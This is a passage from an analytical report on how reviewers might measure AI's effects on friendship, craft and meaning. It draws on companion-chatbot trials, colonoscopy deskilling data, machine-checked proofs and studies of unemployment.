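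In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games. Because assignment was random, a later difference between the groups could be attributed to the chatbot. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, which the researchers measured with 18 questions about things like belonging and time with others.

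That is weaker evidence of harmlessness than it sounds, because only 155 people finished the trial, fewer than 80 in each group. A trial of that size can reliably detect only a fairly large effect, of nearly half a standard deviation. People who saw Replika as more humanlike were also more likely to say it had helped their relationships with family and friends, but their social health scores were no different. A reviewer who only asked these users whether the companion had helped would therefore have got a more positive picture than their scores gave.

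Two other experiments contradict each other more directly. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2026), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as interacting with another person. Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, assigned 296 first-semester university students to spend two weeks either texting a chatbot called Sam, texting a randomly chosen fellow student, or writing a short journal entry each day. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that loneliness fell only among those who texted a person, and that Sam did no better than the journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the fall at about nine percent.

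Timing may explain much of this conflict. Elizabeth Dunn, a psychologist who worked on the student trial, has also found that people feel more connected right after talking to a chatbot. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn calls this "the easy thing to test" and warns that it reveals little about long-term effects. An assembly would probably approve the companions if it measured loneliness at the end of a conversation, but it might prefer to pair residents with each other if it measured after two weeks.

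A much larger experiment measured both how much people wanted a chatbot's company and whether they benefited from it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered the internal workings of an open language model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. About 2,000 British adults talked to one of these versions every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,500 had only one conversation in the month. At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Users of the relationship-seeking versions also felt sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month while their sense that the AI understood them declined.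 Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

Guingrich and Graziano compared Replika with word games rather than human visits, so their result doesn't support replacing a visitor with a chatbot. An assembly could easily read "no discernible benefit" and "no significant harm" as permission to do so, especially if companion chatbots cost less than visits from care workers.

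### Following users for a year

Observational studies, in which people use chatbots as they please, can run longer than trials. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for twelve months. People who had increased their social use of chatbots tended to report more emotional isolation four months later on a single survey question, but they did not tend to report less social connection on a broader measure. The same data could therefore support a finding of harm or of no harm, depending on the measure. On both measures, people who felt worse tended to use chatbots more afterwards, which explains at least some of the link between chatbots and loneliness.

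Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed users of Character.AI, where people talk to chatbots with invented personas, twice, about a year apart. Those who were more socially involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being. The researchers argue that chatbots displace human company. The data fit that explanation but do not establish it, because the researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, and those who reported little company then may have had just as little before. Only 439 of the original 1,182 people returned, mostly because the others had left the website that recruited them. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction helps only with differences they could observe or model.

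The longer-term evidence on Replika has a similar weakness. Researchers at Aalto University in Finland compared Reddit posts by Replika users with those of comparison groups. The users wrote more about relationships, but their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, according to the university's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. The university describes the work as causal. However, the 18 users the team interviewed often said they had turned to a companion during loneliness, grief or a breakup, and a breakup alone could lead someone to write more distressed posts. The comparison groups solve this problem only if their members were going through similar things.

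The studies that can show causation have mostly lasted two to four weeks, and the year-long studies cannot separate the effects of a companion chatbot from the reasons people wanted one.

### Two weeks without AI

Taking a product away can also show what it replaces. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for fourteen days or one day, using a browser extension to block the main services. These people were not looking for a companion, since about 84% said they used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3% of the conversations collected dealt with relationships or personal reflection.

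The table gives the effect of the longer break, compared with the one-day break, in standard deviations:

| Indicator | Effect of two weeks without AI |
|---|---|
| Emotional state | No clear change |
| General psychological well-being | No clear change |
| Time spent working | No clear change |
| Loneliness | Down 0.10 |
| Social support | Up 0.10 |
| In-person interaction | Up 0.18 |

An assembly that had only a satisfaction survey would probably have concluded that the assistants made no difference to people's lives. A loneliness score would have shown a small effect, and a question about whom people had seen would have shown a larger one. This is the best evidence so far that the choice of indicator could determine whether a review detects a loss of human contact.

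Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI, such as a recipe. Asking for a recipe is a reason to ring someone, even if people don't think of it as maintaining a friendship. But about 42% of the comments on social life reported little or no change, and participants knew they had given up AI, which may have affected their answers. Dropout was also uneven, with 26% of the one-day group leaving by the end, against 14% of the other. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for this. In a survey two weeks after the break, the longer group was still less lonely, by 0.16.

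### The friend who is not in the trial

All these scores record how one person feels, and the studies almost never include the other person in the relationship. Zhang and colleagues point out that when someone turns from a friend to a chatbot, the friend also loses company and support, and that no one else gains any, because a chatbot, unlike a telephone or a social network, doesn't connect the user to another person.

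Suppose that Ruth, who is 78, rings her friend Ines every evening. Ruth joins a trial, gets a companion chatbot and starts ringing only on Sundays. Her loneliness score falls from 24 to 20, so the trial records a 4-point improvement. Ines's score rises from 24 to 31, which makes the two of them 3 points lonelier in total, but the trial doesn't measure Ines's loneliness. The result would be even more misleading if Ines had been randomly assigned to the comparison group. The researchers would then find that people with companions scored 11 points better than people without, but 7 of those points would be harm that Ruth's companion had done to Ines.

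Trials also leave most of a user's friends without a companion chatbot, so Ruth's other friends keep ringing her. If the region gave one to everybody over 70, those friends might stop ringing. A forecast for the whole region based on a trial of a few hundred scattered people could miss this entirely.

The assembly could survey everyone, and then Ines's 31 would count. But if Ines also got a companion, liked it, and her score fell to 20, both scores would be better than before and the relationship would be gone, as with the ten households moved off one street. No item on the scale measures attachment to one particular person. Even "I am no longer close to anyone" becomes ambiguous once people count a chatbot as someone. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, users of the warmer versions were more inclined to see the AI as a friend than as a tool.

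Counting contact works better, as the deactivation trial found, but the amount of contact doesn't always match the value of a relationship. A brother who rings twice a year but would drive through the night in an emergency adds almost nothing to the count. A woman who leaves a violent husband loses a daily contact and is better off. Researchers could instead recruit pairs of friends and question both, which would at least include Ines in the data. They would then need a rule for cases where Ruth names Ines as her closest friend but Ines does not name Ruth.

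Friendships also tend to fade slowly. Four weeks of fewer calls might mean nothing, but after five years the two women might not regain their closeness, and by then Ruth may not see the companion as the cause. A decline in ordinary conversation gives some idea of how long such a change could go unnoticed. The psychologist Valeria Pfeifer reanalysed recordings from 22 studies in which more than 2,000 people carried devices that sampled their speech. The number of words people spoke per day fell by 28% between 2005 and 2019, according to the Association for Psychological Science. Pfeifer found this while studying something else, first took it for a mistake, and published it in 2026. Companion chatbots can't have caused the decline, and text messages probably replaced some of the talk. But the decline went on for fourteen years without showing up in any indicator that governments routinely check.

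### People with nobody to ring

Unlike Ruth, many people over 70 have no friend to lose, and for them a companion chatbot may replace only silence or the television. If it makes their evenings easier, withholding it for the sake of friendships they don't have seems harsh. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which a starving person with nothing else should eat. This is a good argument for offering companions to isolated people, and most of the trials above do not address it because they recruited students, existing ChatGPT users or the general public.

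There is little direct evidence on isolated people. *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026) describes a study in which 34 people over 50 who lived alone got an Amazon voice assistant. Their loneliness fell slightly over three months, but everyone had a device, so there was no comparison group to rule out other causes. The fall was larger among those whose device had a screen for video calls. One participant, a man in his sixties with mild cognitive impairment, used his to call a niece he had not seen for a long time. We can't tell from a loneliness score how much relief came from the assistant and how much from the niece.

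An earlier survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), suggests the opposite. Among people with few friends and relatives to confide in, intense use was associated with lower well-being, most strongly when they had come for companionship (summarised in Stanford HAI, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, 2026). If intense use caused the lower well-being, companions would do the most harm to the people with the strongest case for using them. But the survey is correlational, and the unhappiest isolated people may use chatbots the most. Dunn says it remains unknown whether chatbots help or harm people who are severely lonely.

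Isolation can also be temporary. A man whose wife has just died may have nobody to talk to this winter but join a weekly card game by the next, unless a companion chatbot makes him comfortable enough that he never looks for company. Guingrich and Graziano found slight evidence against this worry. After one and two weeks, Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support than people who played word games, although the difference had disappeared by the third week. In another experiment, which Dunn worked on, people who used AI to rehearse a difficult conversation they needed to have were then more likely to have it with the real person.

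Much depends on what else the assembly could offer. The students in Li's trial needed only a phone and a stranger's number, so pairing isolated residents might cost little more than giving each a chatbot. Pairing would be harder to organise for people who are deaf, confused or awake at four in the morning, and some people would rather not take on a stranger's troubles as well as their own. For them, a companion chatbot may well be the best thing available. The assembly could not work out from the region's average loneliness score how many residents are in that position and how many are in Ruth's.

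## Craft in AI-assisted medicine and machine-checked mathematics

Craft includes both skill and the worth of doing and understanding the work oneself, which has no accepted measure. Hospitals measure some skills far better than anyone measures friendship. Doctors who perform colonoscopies, for example, have an accepted performance indicator, and better scores on it are associated with better cancer prevention. Such indicators might lead an assembly to expect craft to be the easiest of the six goods to keep in its review. Once a machine shares the work, however, the figures can stop measuring even the doctor's own skill.

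### Doctors without their AI tool

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for and removes adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. In a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, AI tools that mark suspicious spots on the screen raised this rate by an average of 8.1 percentage points. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025) examines how doctors who regularly use such a tool perform without it.

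The researchers used records from four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the tool came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the tool. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was 27.6 years.

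| Examinations without AI | Before AI arrived (795) | After AI arrived (648) |
|---|---|---|
| Found at least one adenoma or cancer | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas found per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas found per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Found cancer | 0.8% | 1.2% |

The fall in the first row is unlikely to be due to chance alone, although the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The researchers told The Hospitalist that they had expected a small effect at most and had assumed experienced doctors would be less affected.

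Whether AI caused the fall is less certain. The study compared detection before and after AI arrived but had no similar centres that went without it, so anything else that changed between autumn and winter could have contributed. For example, more of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, but the later patients were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower once AI had arrived.

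They did not adjust for workload. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, which might explain the result. The real increase was probably larger, because the second figure leaves out the first 100 examinations at each centre.

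The table also gives no sign that doctors more often missed advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancers. These are so rare that a study of this size could easily fail to detect a modest change.

Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is very little time to forget something learned over 27 years. They may have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen, and looked less hard on days without the tool. A habit like that might disappear after a few weeks of working without it, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. The data end in March 2022, so it is unclear which happened.

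### Better figures from worse doctors

Suppose the doctors really did get worse, and that a hospital leaves the tool on every day, adding 8.1 points to whatever detection rate a doctor would achieve alone. Before the tool, the hospital records a rate of 28.4%. Three months later, the doctors' unaided rate is 22.4%, but with the tool on, the hospital records 30.5%. A manager comparing the two recorded rates would see an improvement of 2.1 points and have no reason to suspect that the doctors' unaided rate had fallen by 6.

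The assumption of a fixed gain is crude. A very good tool might find everything the doctor now misses, and detection rates measured with the tool on would then never show the doctor's loss of skill. The loss came to light in Poland only because the tool was repeatedly turned off during the trial. Even so, the detection lag, from the end of the data to publication in August 2025, was more than three years, although the skill had an accepted indicator and good records.

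In a comment on the study released by the Science Media Centre (2025), one expert sums up one side of the argument as "who cares if more cancer is identified". For patients, this is a strong reply, since 30.5% is better than 28.4%. On the other side, the same expert says that a biased AI could make mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervises it. A doctor who can no longer find adenomas alone is presumably also worse at noticing when the tool misses one, and will be less useful when it breaks down. These are good reasons to keep the skill, but only as a safeguard. If tools became reliable enough, a reviewer who relied on these reasons would let the skill go.

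A hospital could keep reviewing its doctors' unaided skill by switching the tool off on random days. If the trials are right, for about eight in every hundred patients seen on those days, the doctor would find no adenoma but would have found one with the tool. Testing doctors on recorded examinations would avoid this harm but would not test how well they steer the camera.

All 19 Polish doctors had trained before the tool existed. Someone who trains with it from the first day has no earlier rate to compare against, so a comparison like the Polish one could not detect a skill that never formed. Researchers have to study learners directly. *How AI impacts skill formation* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, reports an experiment on programmers learning a new library (a package of ready-made code) with AI help. The invented region's fifteen-year plan would need evidence about learners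 more than about veterans, because by its final year many of the region's nurses and joiners would never have worked without a screen.

### A proof in 17 million lines

The assembly could test whether joiners can still cut a good joint unaided, but such tests would not show whether anything is lost when joiners no longer have a reason to cut one. The best recent evidence on this second part of craft comes from mathematics, where people now accept important results that they cannot read.

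The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It says that all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line, which gives the tightest possible limit on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model Claude. It consisted of a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Alpöge did not publish a conventional paper. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

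Lean's users certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. First, the formal statement had to be the real Riemann hypothesis. It came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it. Second, the code had to compile without errors, and dozens of people confirmed that it did. Third, the code had to prove exactly that statement, not an easier one that looked similar, so two independent tools compared the statement it proved with Mathlib's. Fourth, every step had to be valid, and several checking programs written in different programming languages found that every step was. Two of these programs come with a proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

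A mathematician who wants to know whether the hypothesis is true therefore needs only to read its statement and trust the checkers. Trusting them is much safer than trusting human readers. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, written without AI. Torres reports that another mathematician had been reading the draft for months, and that people using AI models had pointed out problems within about eight hours.

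The check does not explain why the hypothesis is true. The Lean and Mathlib communities end their statement by looking forward to work that will help explain the proof's new ideas. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. He placed a fluids result that had a human-readable proof first and Alpöge's proof last.

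This is close to the best case for an overseer. Nobody can follow the work, but everyone can be sure it achieves its goal, because the goal can be stated precisely. The assembly cannot state precisely what makes a region good. If mathematicians still feel something is missing when their indicator is nearly perfect, better forecasts would not solve the assembly's problem either.

Asking the AI for a readable explanation is only a partial remedy. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on an earlier result that OpenAI announced about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI had released both a written proof and a Lean proof, and the paper shows that the two do not correspond, so people who read the written proof were not reading the argument that the computer had checked.

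### Proofs as a proxy for understanding

The best-known account of what is missing is William Thurston's *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994). It argues that mathematicians succeed by helping people understand mathematics and think about it more clearly, rather than by meeting a quota of theorems. Thurston's example is the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a massive computer calculation, and the proof caused much controversy. Thurston thought the critics wanted to understand the theorem as well as know it was true, and that few of them doubted it.

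Thurston also describes how mathematicians share this understanding by talking to one another. Specialists can often explain the idea of a new proof in minutes, with gestures and sketches, although the written paper takes hours or days to read. A group can keep ideas alive for years in conversation without ever properly writing them down. When newcomers have only the written record, the formal machinery gradually replaces the other ways of thinking. A library of correct proofs could therefore keep growing while the craft of thinking about them declined.

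Thurston had a personal stake in the argument. As *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out, his essay answered an article by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had used one of his results as an example of a grand insight with insufficient proof. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn replied that Thurston was a mathematician of extraordinary power who should be careful about generalising from personal experience. They had a point, since less gifted people may need every step on paper. But the two sides disagreed about how much rigour understanding requires, and neither wanted rigour that nobody understood.

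De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which people can grasp and use. For most of history the two usually came together, because anyone who wanted to write a very long and intricate logical proof had to understand some of its main ideas first. Universities could therefore reward proofs and get understanding as well. Understanding was protected because proofs depended on it, just as neighbourly ties are protected on a street that is safe only because neighbours look out for one another. That protection ended when AI could produce proofs without human understanding.

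Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, asks in *If math is more than proof* (2026) what could replace proofs as the proxy. He proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", which show where each new idea comes from and why anyone would think of it. He admits that their quality, unlike a proof's validity, has no yes-or-no answer, and writes, "There will never be Lean for motivated explanations." He thinks mathematicians should accept a more subjective standard anyway.

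Understanding is not quite the same as craft. If an AI system wrote a beautiful 50-page explanation of the Riemann proof, mathematicians would understand the proof without having done the work. De Toffoli and Duede think mathematicians would still have much to do, such as inventing concepts, asking new questions, and educating one another. But an AI that could find and explain the proof might well do most of that too.

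In that case the value of the work would have to lie in doing it, as it does in a game. People often support this view by pointing out that chess and Go players kept playing after computers beat them. De Toffoli and Duede agree that playing Go well can be an achievement even in defeat, but they consider treating mathematics as a game an unnecessary retreat.

Much of a problem's value can lie in people's work on it, as a warning posted on 3 September suggests (Tao, 2026). Whether the equations of fluid flow can break down matters little for weather forecasts, which already work well enough. Tao hoped that the problem would lead to further advances in the field, and feared that a mainly AI-generated solution could spoil it for that purpose. A count of solved problems would have recorded such a solution only as a gain.

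### New rules for papers and jobs

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has already changed its review process so that understanding counts again. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. Someone who wrote such a paper would probably be unable to explain the result or say what should come next.

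The 99-member committee for the 2027 conference adopted several rules by vote and calls them experiments. Nobody may submit more than five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, because authors should be willing to stand behind their work. Everybody may use language models but should disclose how. At least one author must also explain each paper in a video of 20 to 30 minutes. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allows AI to help with the slides, but the speaker must be a visible human author. Reviewers do not have to watch the video, but if they do, they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

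That last rule is unusual because reviewers may turn down a correct theorem, perhaps one checked by computer, if its authors do not seem to understand it. They have no numerical measure of understanding, so they use their own judgement.

But the rules are only partly a defence of craft. Two of the committee's three reasons for them are practical worries about too many papers and too many mediocre ones. The previous two conferences had about 800 submissions each. The committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 this time, and STOC lists 1,665, even with the limit of five per author. The third reason is that talks are useless to the audience if the speaker cannot answer basic questions.

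A video is also a weak test because nobody can interrupt it, so an author could sound convincing for half an hour by rehearsing a script written by AI. The rules protect only understanding, so an author who lets AI find the whole proof, studies it for a month and then explains it well fully complies. The conference will not announce its decisions until February 2027, so it is too early to know how strictly reviewers will apply the new rule.

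Some theory faculty want universities to make a similar change, and *How Will We Judge* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes their two recommendations. The faculty recommend that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any number of earlier ones, and that they test how well the candidate understands those works, for instance in a "chalk talk" at a blackboard, where people can ask questions. A chalk talk is a better test than a video, but it takes much more of the reviewers' time.

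The limit of three has precedents. Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, writes that many European committees and funders already judge people on a few chosen papers. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, adds that universities were counting papers long before AI, and asks why it took AI to make them put quality first. As a department chair, Fortnow asked each candidate to upload one paper, but is not sure that every paper was read. Fortnow also suggests that an AI interviewer could check how well candidates understand their research. That would save time, but the department would rely on an AI's report about whether people understand AI-produced work.

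In Boston, officials took years to accept that clearance had destroyed a community. Mathematicians and computer scientists noticed the threat to understanding within months, and Tao warned about it before the largest results appeared. The main difference is probably that they review one another's work, so those who stood to lose the good also decided what to count. Joiners and nurses in the invented region would have no say in that decision unless some of them sat in the assembly.

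### Catching up with the machines

The loss of understanding may be temporary. On 25 November, five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of the proof that they had rewritten with Claude. It has about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original, and a more readable edition has 300,000. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the short edition proves exactly the same theorems and passes all the computer checks.

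Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, is also writing a guide to the proof for human readers, with help from three AI systems. The 22 November draft is 265 pages long. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. This is fast progress for two days' work, but it also shows that a shorter proof can still be far from one that people understand.

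On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans seemed to have understood almost none of the results. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Scott Aaronson and had worked towards the conjecture for many years, could not read the proof without AI help and called its central construction "some alien craziness".

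Within a month, Moshkovitz had studied the proof closely with several leading experts, including Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture, and with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. Aaronson reports that Moshkovitz gave two well-received whiteboard talks on it and was to give another in Austin on 4 November. Aaronson thought that by then Moshkovitz probably understood the proof as well as anyone.

This is the best evidence that people can recover understanding after a machine has done the work, and it answers much of Thurston's worry for results that experts care about. But these experts had spent years trying to prove the conjecture themselves, which presumably helped them recognise what was new in the AI's construction. Students who start now may never spend years stuck on an open problem, and it is unclear whether they could recover understanding in the same way in 2045. A famous conjecture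 also attracts a team of its best specialists, while most of the other results from October will get far less attention. Nobody would form such a team to understand 40,000 linked measures on buses and clinics unless the assembly paid for one.

### Crafts that nobody misses

A more basic reply is that people have lost many crafts and do not miss them. Clerks once added long columns of figures in their heads and scribes copied books by hand, and some of them must have been proud of their work. Hardly anyone today would give up calculators or printing to bring those crafts back, and a review that had protected those jobs would have made knowledge more expensive for everyone else.

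This is a good argument against protecting every craft, but the fact that nobody misses a craft is weak evidence that losing it did no harm. The scribes who might have missed copying are dead, and people who never learned it have no basis for comparison. Later generations would be equally content whether they had adapted to a narrower life or found crafts they liked better, such as programming. They have often found better crafts, because new tools have usually created new skills, but this would be less likely under a planner whose tools could also do the new work.

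The crafts people keep practising when they no longer have to are more informative. Millions of people study chess although nobody needs human players, and plenty of people knit although shops sell cheap jumpers. They evidently value these crafts for more than the product. These examples also show that a craft can survive without a planner's help, so an assembly might reasonably leave craft to people's free time.

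Whether a craft would survive as a hobby depends on the craft. Chess needs only a board and an opponent, but a surgeon cannot operate as a hobby. A joiner who used to practise for forty hours a week might manage five at weekends, without an apprentice or a customer who needs the table. Whether people also depend on work for a sense of purpose is a separate question. An assembly could at least ask residents how many hours a week they spend on something they are good at. The answers would include the joiner's weekend hours, but would not show that the joiner spends the rest of the week following instructions on a screen.

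## Meaning in studies of paid work and unemployment

A joiner who follows instructions on a screen still has a job, but the invented region's plan could eliminate the need for joiners and nurses while paying every household enough to reach the forecast income of €38,000. The assembly's summary page would look the same, but residents' lives might have less meaning. Most of the evidence on this comes from research on unemployment. Unemployed people usually lose income as well as work, so the effects of the two losses are hard to separate.

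### An Austrian village after its factory closed

Marienthal, a village of about 1,500 people near Vienna, grew up around a textile factory that closed in 1929. More than two years later, a team of psychologists from Vienna came to study how long unemployment had affected the village. In *Marienthal* (1933), Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel report that about three-quarters of families lived on unemployment payments and that household income had suddenly dropped to about a quarter of its former level.

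The researchers wanted both exact numbers and close knowledge of people's lives. One lived in the village for about six weeks. Others handed out clothing, ran a free medical clinic and taught dressmaking, which gave them a reason to be in people's homes. They compiled a file on each of the 478 families, recorded 62 life histories, and asked 80 people to write down how they had spent a day.

Library loans fell by 49% between 1929 and 1931, although people had so much free time, the library had stopped charging, and it had recently acquired more books. On the time sheets, men struggled to account for their days. One man's entry for part of the morning was "In the meantime midday comes around", and he recorded a whole hour for a trip to a shop three minutes from his house. Of 100 men, 35 spent the morning idle, for example standing about in the street, and another 31 did little beyond minor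 chores like fetching water. The researchers also watched the main street from a window, hidden from view, and counted how often people stopped. Of 68 men, 39 stopped at least three times, compared with only 3 of 32 women.

The women had lost factory jobs too and were just as poor, but they still had households to run. Jahoda and colleagues found no evidence that the women's sense of time had broken down as the men's had, so poverty alone probably doesn't explain the men's empty days. Yet the women also wanted to go back to the factory, not only for the wages but for the company and variety that housework had not replaced. Many had once done their housework late at night after an eight-hour shift and said they preferred that routine.

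Money still mattered a great deal. The researchers sorted families by attitude, from "unbroken" to "apathetic", and attitude closely followed income. Unbroken families averaged 34 schillings a month per adult or equivalent, and apathetic ones averaged 19. The most energetic people may also have left before the team arrived. Lazarsfeld later admitted that the team had probably never had good sampling procedures and had developed its categories by intuition.

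### Contented families without plans

The team estimated that 70% of families were "resigned". They kept their homes in order and looked after their children, but had no plans or hopes and had cut their wants to the bare necessities. They also had "an overall feeling of relative well-being". Lazarsfeld (1932) explains in *An unemployed village* that people's wants had shrunk along with their means, so they did not feel the full pressure of their situation. Even children had adapted. The Christmas presents that Marienthal's schoolchildren wished for would have cost about 12 schillings on average, compared with 36 for those that children from nearby villages wished for.

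A satisfaction survey might therefore have found most of these families fairly content. Some other indicators would also have looked good, since adults' health improved at first because they no longer breathed factory dust, and fist fights after political meetings had died down. Income and the children's poor health would have alarmed a reviewer, but a plan that replaced the lost wages would have dealt with much of that.

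The team reports that officials and social workers tended to notice outbreaks of despair or revolt, and were at first rather hostile to the finding that unemployment mostly made people passive. They accepted it after comparing it with their own experience. The researchers reached this finding within months, but only because they had lived and worked among people who were not complaining very loudly.

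### Jahoda's list

Jahoda spent much of her later career working out what the factory had provided besides pay. Paul, Scholl and colleagues (2023), in *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health*, set out her theory, which distinguishes income, the obvious function of a job, from five "latent" functions that nobody designs jobs to provide:

- Time structure: a job imposes a rhythm on the day, the week and the year.
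- Social contact: it brings people together regularly with others outside their family.
- Collective purpose: it makes them useful to others and part of something larger than themselves.
- Status: it earns them recognition.
- Activity: it gives them goals that get them moving.

Of the five benefits Jahoda attributed to paid work, collective purpose is the closest to meaning. She thought that hobbies and volunteering could supply some of each benefit, but usually not enough, or not regularly enough, to replace a job.

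Paul and colleagues tested this by combining the results of many earlier studies. Employed people reported more of all five latent functions than people who were unemployed or outside the labour force. Retired people lacked these functions almost as much as unemployed people did, but were less short of money. The results for homemakers were unclear, which fits the women of Marienthal. Income and the five functions together accounted for 19% of the variation in mental health. These are correlations, and some may arise because poor mental health makes it harder to get and keep a job.

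### Work or cash in a refugee camp

In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment to separate the effects of work from those of money. They randomly divided 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, aged 18 to 45, into three groups. Rohingya refugees there may not take formal jobs and cannot easily travel to informal ones. One group got paid survey work, another got a weekly cash payment of equal value without having to work, and a control group got neither.

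The work raised psychosocial well-being substantially more than the cash did. According to the 2021 version of the paper, the cash did not improve well-being, although each weekly payment was more than twice recipients' savings at the start of the experiment. The benefits of work were concentrated among men.

The researchers also found that 66% of those with jobs were willing to keep working for a while without pay. Because these people were very poor, this is stronger evidence than a survey answer about how much they valued work. Some may have hoped that free work would lead to more paid work later, and the alternative was to sit in a camp with little to do. Even so, it is hard to see why so many would agree if they wanted only wages.

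For the assembly, the cash group matters most because a plan that pays people and removes their jobs would put them in a similar position. But the region's residents could travel, study, join clubs and start projects, and might find in those what the refugees found in survey work. The experiment also compared a whole job with no job, so we can't tell from it how much of the benefit came from meaning and how much from company or a reason to get up. To find out, researchers would need to compare a useful job with an equally sociable and well-paid one that achieved nothing.

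### Guaranteed jobs in Marienthal

Ninety years after the original research, Austria's employment service offered a job to every long-term unemployed person in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that now includes Marienthal. The programme ran from October 2020 to March 2024. Kasy and Lehner, who describe it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025), helped design it as an experiment. They matched the first 62 participants in pairs by age, sex, education and similar characteristics, then randomly chose one person from each pair to start four months before the other.

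After about eight weeks of training, participants either took a subsidised job with an ordinary employer or worked for a new social enterprise, which did childcare, gardening, carpentry and renovation. The organisers tried to make the work meaningful, and some participants proposed their own projects, such as planning a bike trail or refurbishing the local museum. Taking a job was voluntary, but nobody who got an offer after the training turned it down.

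Kasy and Lehner surveyed both groups in February 2021, when only the early group had begun work. The table gives average scores from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The last column shows how often chance alone would produce a result at least as favourable to the early group.

| Outcome | Still waiting | Early group | Due to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective well-being | 0.58 | 0.73 | 3% |
| Social recognition | 0.62 | 0.75 | 3% |
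| Activity | 0.56 | 0.67 | 6% |
| Social interaction | 0.57 | 0.65 | 12% |
| Collective purpose | 0.55 | 0.62 | 16% |
| Time structure | 0.67 | 0.72 | 17% |
| Social status | 0.60 | 0.59 | 61% |

Symptoms of anxiety and depression did not clearly change either. An index of the benefits Jahoda described rose from 0.57 to 0.68, an increase very unlikely to be due to chance. But financial strain, one of the index's six parts, improved the most. Without it, the index would have risen by about 0.09 instead of 0.11.

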